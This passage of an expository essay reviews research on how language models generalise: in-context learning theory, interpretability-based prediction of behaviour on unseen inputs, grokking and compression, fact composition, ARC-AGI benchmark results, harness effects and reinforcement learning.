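Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing for the same kind of task from the data alone, with no fitted constants. They replace urns with "topics" and colours with token types. If there are D topics and K token types, memorising means estimating about DK numbers. A learner that uses its data perfectly has a remaining error of about

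DK / (2 × number of training tokens)

so it can specialise only once the training tokens far outnumber DK. The general solution is a much smaller target, a linear map from counts to predictions with K² numbers, however many topics there are. In one of their set-ups D was 512 and K was 32, which makes about 16,000 numbers against 1,024. As predicted, the transformer found the general solution first and later got worse on new topics as it specialised.

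Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a sufficiently expressive model must specialise in the end. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that a model of limited size may never do so. Their two-layer transformers learned sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, according to one of a fixed set of probability tables. They identify two thresholds in the number of tables:

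- Below the first, the model memorises the tables and never learns to predict well from new ones.
- Between the two, it learns the general solution and later replaces it with memorised tables.
- Above the second, it appears to keep the general solution indefinitely, probably because it can't store and retrieve that many tables.

Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits and found that selection and generalisation use different ones. The general solution is an induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them. The memorising circuit pools information from the whole sequence into a representation of which table is in use, and later layers respond to that representation, which closely resembles a function vector. Finding a function vector in a language model is therefore evidence, but not proof, of selection on that task, because they also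 showed that a simplified version of the memorising circuit can generalise in some conditions.

Language models are much larger than these transformers and train on far more varied text, so nobody can directly tell which side of a threshold they are on. They might well be on different sides for different kinds of task, memorising common tasks and learning general procedures for those with too many variants in the training text to store.

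### Gradient descent in the activations

Ridge regression describes what a transformer computes, but not the steps it takes to compute it. One proposal is that attention layers carry out gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, on a much smaller model that exists only in the activations. For example, suppose the smaller model is y = wx, where w is a single unknown number. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), which fit y = 3x, and asks for y when x = 4.

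Start with w = 0. For the usual squared error, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) = η(3 + 12) = 15η

With η = 1/5, w is 3 and the prediction for x = 4 is 12. But the same prediction can also be written as

wx = η[y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x)] = (3 × 4 + 6 × 8)/5 = 12

In this form, each bracket measures how well an example's input matches the new one, which determines how much of that example's answer to add. An attention head does nearly the same thing. Without the normalization that makes its shares sum to one, it can do exactly this calculation. One step usually won't get as close to the right answer as it does here, but further layers can take more steps.

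Dong and colleagues extended the analysis to prompts in which x and y are separate tokens, as they are in real text. In their simplified transformers, the first layer joins each x to its y, and each remaining layer performs one step of an improved form of gradient descent.

Critics doubt that language models learn in context by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that most of the supporting experiments use models trained specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, and that the weights in the theoretical constructions don't resemble those of real models. They also found that in-context learning and actual gradient descent on the same examples changed LLaMA 7B's output in different ways.

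The order of examples is another problem for the gradient descent explanation. The sum above is the same whichever pair comes first, but the accuracy of the small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained changed by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four examples were reordered. A more complicated version of gradient descent could depend on order, but it would be harder to distinguish from other kinds of learning.

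Even if the proposal is right, the small model can quickly find a new weighting of the large model's features, but it can't produce a feature that the large model's weights don't already compute.

### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization*, by Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), examines a language model that infers from its prompt that it should add one to each sum. The prompt is "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", and the consistent answer is 7. A model that only recognised addition would output 6.

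Tracing individual connections between components with activation patching shows that the circuit for off-by-one addition, where every example's answer is one more than the true sum, has the same structure as an induction head but operates on functions instead of tokens. Heads detect the difference between the expected sum and the answer in the earlier examples, and carry "add one" to the position where the model has to answer. Several heads do this in parallel, each contributing a different part of the function. The model also uses this mechanism for other tasks, such as addition in base 8 and multiple-choice questions where the examples always give the letter after the correct one.

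The model could already do ordinary addition and add one. The prompt supplied the instruction to add one to the sum, so the model seems to have combined the two operations rather than retrieved a stored function for this task. False sums like "1+1=3" appear in jokes and puzzles, so the combination may have been in the training text. But the same heads also shift letters, which suggests that the weights contain a fairly general way of passing a correction from the examples to the question, rather than a stored program for each altered task.

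This also shows how a model might get around the limit in the Bayesian account. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that a model that infers which task it has been given can't directly select a task that had zero probability in training, but it can select familiar parts of the task and combine them.

### The Caesar cipher

Chollet gave Patel an example that should distinguish a stored function from a newly built one. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said that language models could do this for shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but would fail with an arbitrary shift like nine. He argued that a model able to work out the procedure for itself could handle any shift, because changing the number doesn't make the problem more complex.

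To encode "cat" with a shift of 9, we number the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26 and add 9 to the number of each letter in the word. C is 3 and becomes 12, which is l. A is 1 and becomes 10, which is j. T is 20 and becomes 29, which is past the end of the alphabet, so we subtract 26 to get 3, which is c. The result is "ljc".

A model that had memorised only the table for a shift of 3 couldn't look up the answer for a shift of 9, but it could apply its table three times, going from "cat" to "fdw" to "igz" to "ljc". Whether it can do so depends on both what it has stored and how many steps it can take before it has to answer.

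McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded such messages far better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts. Chollet was right that familiar shifts were much easier, but his example of 5 was slightly wrong, because models did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but not 5.

The results changed when models wrote out their steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode shift-cipher messages letter by letter. The models could decode uncommon shifts, which they could rarely have done if they had only memorised tables for common ones. But they made more errors when a shift required more counting, and memorisation still gave them an advantage on common shifts, whereas a general procedure followed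 perfectly would be equally accurate on every shift. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the decoded text was. The models seem to have carried out a general procedure unreliably, with help from memory.

It also weakens Chollet's argument that the number of places shouldn't matter. Someone who counts along the alphabet has more chances to make a mistake over nine places than over three, even though the rule is the same. So a lower score at nine doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the general rule.

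McCoy and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. Like its predecessors, o1 still did better when the task or the answer was common, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. For a shift cipher, a model that can run code can instead write a short program with the shift as a variable. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on ARC puzzles, models that write out a function and models that predict the answer directly mostly solve different puzzles, even after training on the same problems.

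Chollet's claim therefore described 2023 models fairly well when they answered immediately. A failure at nine under those conditions shows that the model can't produce the rule in a single pass through its layers, but the weights may still contain the pieces it needs to build the rule when it can write down the steps.

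## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behaviour on unseen inputs

Gao and colleagues understood one small model's bracket circuit well enough to predict that it would close long nested lists wrongly. A good account of generalisation should regularly let people predict which new inputs a model will handle. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats being predictive as a requirement for interpretations, along with being falsifiable and reproducible. Its example is a translation model whose choice of gender might depend on the person's gender or only on their profession. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can only tell which is right by testing the model on unfamiliar inputs where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

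### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used mechanisms that earlier research had identified to predict whether Llama 3 8B's answers would be right. In one task, the prompt asks whether an item costs between two given prices. The proposed algorithm compares the item's price with each limit and answers "yes" if it passes both checks. The researchers then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their main method works roughly as follows:

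1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as "below the upper limit".
2. Run the model on the new prompt and save that part of its activations.
3. Copy it into runs on several of the familiar prompts, and check whether the outputs change as the algorithm says they should.
4. The more reliably they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

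Huang and colleagues compared this check with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own output. The other is a probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations at the prompt's last token. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Where a method has several versions, the table gives the best score.

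| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| "Mary and John" sentences, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
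| Instruction following, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The mechanism check did best on eight of the ten changes the researchers tested. On familiar price prompts the probe scored 0.955, higher than the mechanism check's 0.907, but it lost most of its predictive power when the currency changed. It had evidently learned signs of a correct answer that held only for the original prompts. The mechanism check had a smaller advantage on the exam questions. These cover many subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers them.

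Huang and colleagues also suggest that when two representations do equally well under intervention, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors. They found that some early-layer representations strongly affected the output but poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes them either way.

However, the method can be used to assess an answer only after running the model on the new prompt and examining its activations, so it is closer to detecting failures than predicting them. It was also tested only on small departures from familiar inputs, since every change left the task the same.

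### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted a real forecast. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- **Counting:** a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** in addition, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the string.

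The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't correctly nested, and the training data contained no strings of this kind. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they disagreed about the new ones. Some counted brackets, and some came close to following the nesting rule. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified many of them. An accurate description of how these 18 models classified familiar strings would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour on new ones.

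Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so looking for one would miss about a third of them.

The rule can also be predicted without looking inside the model, from its number of layers, number of heads and strength of weight decay. When Li and colleagues tested predictions on new models trained with familiar settings, these settings did better than the attention heads (0.95 against 0.85, on the same scale as in the table above). But when they held out every model that shared a particular depth and weight decay, the settings fell to 0.54, while the attention heads still scored 0.73. Looking inside was therefore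 most useful for models unlike those already tested.

They repeated the test on 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the grammatical rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 40% of the models without such a head. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did so, so 76% is not far above the overall rate.

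The heads that predicted a rule often did not help to carry it out. Li and colleagues flattened the attention in the bracket models, so that every head drew equally on all earlier tokens. Models with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect if the head helped, but models with the other type followed it more, so that type had hindered them. In the question models, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's behaviour and finding its causes are separate goals. Their results support the idea that a model's internals contain information about its behaviour on unseen inputs, but not the idea that one must know the correct mechanism to use that information.

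The same experiment also raises a problem for the usual way of testing mechanisms, because a component that seems dispensable on familiar inputs can still matter a great deal on new ones. Flattening the attention lowered the bracket models' scores by only 0.6 percentage points on familiar strings but had large effects on new strings.

### Simplifications that fit only familiar inputs

Any description of a mechanism leaves something out, and the missing part may be what the model needs on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by replacing part of a network with a simplified version and running both the original and the simplified network. Their two-layer transformers predicted closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second attention layer finds the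 most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers kept only the few strongest dimensions of the vectors this layer compares, a common step before plotting or interpreting such vectors.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The strongest dimensions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is often sufficient in easy cases. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

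A different simplification, which forced the layer to attend only to its best match, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model agreed well with the original on new patterns at nesting depths seen in training. On more deeply nested strings, the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. When they simplified one head that behaved like an induction head, agreement with the original model on these names fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so the gap depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data.

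*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a reason why this can happen. A network may represent an easy feature much more strongly than a hard one, even if it uses both. In one demonstration, keeping only the two strongest dimensions of a small network preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. The hard feature needed at least four dimensions. A simplification that captures most of the variation in a model's activations can therefore lose a feature completely.

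### Olympiad mathematics

These tests used small models or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition to test prediction on models that are strong at mathematics. Each entry receives a model, a problem it has solved, and a type of change to the problem. The entry has to predict whether the model will still answer correctly after changes of that type.

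The organisers planned to use 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them never published on the internet. Mathematicians turn each solution into a short program with variables in place of numbers, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they like. For a geometry problem about a triangle, the program takes the three side lengths and computes the answer. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it fails on most of the variants. With at least eight models, this gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 hidden test cases. Each case specifies how the problem changes, which also addresses the vagueness of "out of distribution".

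The organisers tried two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on a task where guessing would score 50%. A probe on the model's activations scored 58.4%, barely better than chance given its margin of 7.5 points. A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned scored 69.2%, with a margin of about 10 points. Neither baseline uses a description of how the model solves the problem, so predictions that do use one can be compared against these scores. Barez and colleagues list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the things that developers of powerful AI systems don't fully understand.

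### Grokking and compression

Using a mechanism to predict behaviour on unseen inputs assumes that training has produced a mechanism general enough to apply to them. A network could fit its training data by memorising it, so it isn't obvious why it would learn anything more general.

In their 2024 interview, Patel cited grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general method, as evidence that deep learning can get beyond memorisation. Chollet replied that researchers had known about it for decades and that it was an instance of the minimum description length principle. In his account, the network starts with a memorised list of answers, and further training simplifies this until it generalises. He called the result "memorization plus regularization". Patel asked whether that was just another name for generalisation, and Chollet agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization".

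The principle says that the best explanation of some data is the one that minimises

length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule

Suppose the data are pairs of digits, each with the last digit of their sum, such as 7, 8 → 5. The sender and receiver both already know the pairs, so only the answers need describing. Listing each answer takes log₂10, or about 3.3 bits. Suppose the rule "add them and keep the last digit" takes 100 bits to write down. For 10 pairs, the list is shorter, at 33 bits. For 60 pairs, the list takes 199 bits, while the rule still takes 100. The rule also gives the answers for the other 40 of the 100 possible pairs, which the list doesn't cover.

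The second term covers exceptions. If five of the 60 answers are misprints, the description must also include the position and value of each, which takes about nine bits per misprint. The total is about 146 bits, still shorter than the list. In networks, weight decay has a similar effect when the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, as it did in the modular-addition network.

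Patel and Chollet agree that compression yields generalisation but disagree about how far it goes. Patel argued that one program that performs many skills is shorter than a separate program for each, so a growing model should progress from single skills to more general ones, and eventually to fluid intelligence. Chollet agreed that the need to compress makes models share pieces between programs, but still held that a fitted curve can generalise only locally.

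The principle alone doesn't settle this, because the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. The figure of 100 bits would be lower in a language with a built-in command for the last digit. For a network, the "language" is its architecture and training procedure. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the same pressure to simplify, weight decay, made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting but models with one or three layers more likely to count. A short rule can also fit all the training data and still be wrong for new inputs, as counting was for the bracket models that should have learned nesting.

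### Procedures in the training text

One way to find out what a language model has compressed is to identify the training documents that contribute to its answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this with two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted for slightly more in training, so they didn't have to retrain the model for each document. For each model, they scored 5 million documents on their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

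If the models retrieved memorised answers, documents containing those answers should have been among the most influential. That was often true for facts but hardly ever for mathematics:

| Questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with answers to individual steps, but those documents had little influence.

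The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. When the questions asked for a slope, documents that gave the method as code or a formula were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did pairs of questions from different mathematical tasks.

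The findings of Ruis and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that the models look up answers to these problems. But they are compatible with Chollet's view, because he already describes solving ax + b = c as reapplying a learned procedure. Ruis and colleagues found models using a procedure that works for many numbers, not constructing a new one. The lack of overlap between tasks also fits Chollet's claim that the procedures are local.

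The 5 million documents are a small part of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the rest might include more influential documents with the answers. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and their influence estimates cover only the MLP layers.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained models on sequences generated by formal languages and simple algorithms, and found that different types of sequence improved different algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a brief early stage of training on such abstract data improves later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics, including in larger models. Some of what a network learns from a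 procedure is evidently useful well beyond the symbols it was trained on. This is harder to reconcile with a strictly local store, although the model still needs a great deal of ordinary training afterwards.

### Combining facts

A network can learn a general procedure and still fail to apply it to some of the facts it has learned. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts with the structure of "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also included combined facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which the models had to produce without writing down the intermediate step. For 5% of the basic facts, the training data included the facts but no combinations of them.

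In the main run, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9% of unseen combinations of facts right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right if the underlying facts had appeared in other combinations during training. It got none right if it had seen the facts only individually, even after 2 million steps.

Description length, meaning how much the network has to store, explains the delayed success. With 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each, the training data in this run contained 40,000 basic facts. It also contained 7.2 combined facts for every basic fact that could appear in one, or about 274,000. Memorising them all requires storing roughly 314,000 facts, whereas a network that combines facts has to store at most two copies of each basic fact, or 80,000. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of combined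 to basic facts to 18, the network reached 97% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts at the same ratio made no such difference, because it increases both storage requirements in the same proportion.

The circuit explains the failure. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and put "Michelle" into the residual stream. The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth, so they need their own copy of that fact. Training gives them a copy only if the fact was the second step in some training example, and the held-back facts never were. A function-level description, such as "the model combines two facts", would not have included this limit.

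Wang and colleagues trained separate models to compare the attributes of two entities, and the models succeeded even when the facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. Comparing two people's ages takes two lookups, but neither depends on the other. The lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers then compare the results, so the model needs to store each fact only once.

If this account is right and upper layers can't read what lower layers have stored, letting layers share their weights should fix the problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied transformers with shared weights. After about a million training steps, these models learned to combine facts that had appeared only by themselves. Adding training examples that used these facts in both positions produced the same kind of circuit in less than a third of the time.

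Even then, the models hadn't learned a fully general rule. He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts and tested them on combinations of new and old facts. When the new fact came first, the models could often complete the second step immediately. When it came second, they found the intermediate entity but couldn't reach the answer from it without much more training. Sharing weights had removed one obstacle, but the second half of the circuit still depended on which facts it had been trained on.

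He and colleagues trained another model with extra examples that used the held-back facts only as the second step. Its accuracy on those facts rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, and reached a similar level, but it didn't get its answers by way of the intermediate entity. The original test scores didn't reveal this difference, but it showed when the researchers taught both kinds of model new facts. This model memorised the new facts but failed to combine them with old ones, while the models that used the intermediate entity could often combine them when the new fact came first.

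## Whether either account explains multi-step reasoning and new discoveries

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet what would convince him that language models were on the path to AGI (AI as generally intelligent as a person). Chollet wanted "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the spot to a task not covered by its training data. He argued that training can't replace this ability, because the world keeps changing and even millions of training tasks are a negligible share of all possible tasks.

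Patel also asked about a language model scoring 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet doubted that this would happen and said that if it did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles could still be relying on memory. A high score therefore meets his condition only if the task is new and the model adapts while working on it.

### Scores on three versions of ARC

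ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but tests whether a system can combine concepts it has already learned, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out what each action does and what the goal is, then form a model of the game and plan with it. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so a model that takes too many actions to win loses points. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

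| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best available models | under 1% |
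| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from Chollet's analysis of o3 for ARC Prize, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from a later ARC Prize report. o3's 3% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025), and the March 2026 figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation). Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the GPT-6.2 Astra results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). "Standard" and "adapted" refer to the software through which the model plays.

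The early scores fit Chollet's original view well. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, models gained a great deal of knowledge, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only five percentage points. Years earlier, simple programs with almost no knowledge had scored up to 50% by trying combinations of basic operations.

Then o3 passed Patel's 80% mark after six months. Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. But OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model. So it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. The later scores are better evidence on this point, because they fell only when models faced a new kind of puzzle and then a new kind of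 task, and they recovered both times.

### The chain of thought as a program

Chollet extended his account to explain o3. He proposed that o3 still stores vector programs but also recombines them into a new program. That program is the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. In his account, the model searches through possible chains, using the stored programs to select which steps to try.

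A model that has stored only one shift of the Caesar cipher, for example, can build larger shifts by writing out the result and applying the stored function again. The weights don't have to contain the combined function, because the text holds the intermediate results and the model reads them back in. In a single pass, the model can carry out only as many successive steps as its layers allow, but it can carry out more steps by writing more lines. It can also search, by going back and trying another line when one turns out to be wrong.

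Chollet said he could only speculate about how o3 worked. He supposed that a separate evaluator model guided the search, perhaps in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned board games by playing itself. He attributed the tens of millions of tokens a puzzle could take to the many paths the search had to explore. But o3 used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples for each of 100 puzzles and 5.7 billion with 1,024 samples, which is about 56,000 per sample in both cases. The more expensive run apparently simply made many more attempts of the same length rather than searching more deeply.

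He also named two weaknesses of programs written in ordinary language. A computer can't run them to check whether they work, so another model has to judge them, and it may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. The system also relied on human-written examples of reasoning, whereas AlphaZero needed no human games.

Neither weakness now applies to all models. Some developers apply reasoning training directly to a pretrained model, rewarding only correct final answers. As for checking, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system in which a language model delegates part of the work to a builder that writes a theory of the game as executable code and tests it. Tycho scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra, without such help, writing down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play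 and plan its moves.

### Whether this rescues the account

In the revision, Chollet kept his description of what language models store but dropped his main claim about what they can't do. He had said that language models fetch programs and barely synthesise them. He later said that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm".

Whether this concedes the point depends on where the search happens. If o3 was a language model inside a separate search program, Chollet could say that the model only fetched stored programs and the search program did the synthesis. But a model trained to reason can also produce its chain of thought as a single stretch of text, one token at a time. If the model proposes a rule in that text, tests it on the examples and rejects it, then the same weights do both the fetching and the searching. The store would have to include programs for building programs,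 and it would no longer follow that a store of learned functions can generalise only locally.

Patel had raised this possibility in 2024. He said many people who believed in scaling also thought models needed reinforcement learning or more computation per question, but expected this to be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet replied, "It is everything." The addition made a very large difference, as Chollet had said it would, but developers found a way to make it within months, which gives some support to the expectation Patel described.

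In a 2025 talk that The Decoder summarised, Chollet grouped o3 with other methods that let a system change its own state while solving a problem. He still planned to use two separate components: a neural network to extract reusable pieces from data and suggest promising candidates, and a symbolic search to assemble them into an exact program. The success of reasoning models weakens the argument that only this plan would work, though it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

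By March 2026 he was making much the same criticism of models' performance on ARC-AGI-3. He told Fast Company that models were lost in the games because they relied on "memorization and retrieval" and had never seen anything like them. He said a model would need to learn one concept on the first level, reuse it on the next while learning another, and work out cause and effect by experimenting. Solving the games "the right way", without brute force or training on millions of similar games, would require the ingredients of human intelligence "on a very small scale". He added that this would be a step in the right direction but not human-level intelligence, because the games take minutes and a person learns for decades.

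Within six months, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the adapted set-up, and it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By Chollet's standard it has those ingredients, unless OpenAI trained it on huge numbers of similar games. Outsiders can't check the training data, but Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, which suggests that he took the result seriously.

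### Changing only the software around a model

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games with two different harnesses. With the same weights, changing the harness raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on this measure.

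The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long.

OpenAI sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra found a similar gap. The model's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness that lets it keep notes, compared with 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly understood the immediate effect of an action but had a false theory of the game. OpenAI's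 result suggests that part of the difficulty came from the lost reasoning, because a model can't easily correct a theory it doesn't remember forming.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a benchmark score to infer what the weights contain. It also fits the idea that the chain of thought is a program, since the harness in effect deleted that program after every move.

One result fits that idea less well. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". The growing record of moves and results may have partly substituted for written reasoning, or the model may do more within a single pass than Chollet's revised account allows. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

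Some harnesses do more than preserve a model's memory. When the company Symbolica announced high scores with its own software, Chollet objected in a forum discussion, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, that the set-up was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts. The objection is fair, because people who put advice about the games into the prompt have written part of the program themselves. Specialised software may not be necessary, however. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* compares two specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, with a method that keeps the game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. The scores were similar, and the log method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

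### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, often 8 or 16, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the pretrained model ("base model") could already produce the correct solutions, training seems to select from what the model had stored, but otherwise it has added something.

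The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful even though it can solve fewer problems.

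Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on mathematics, code and visual problems when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

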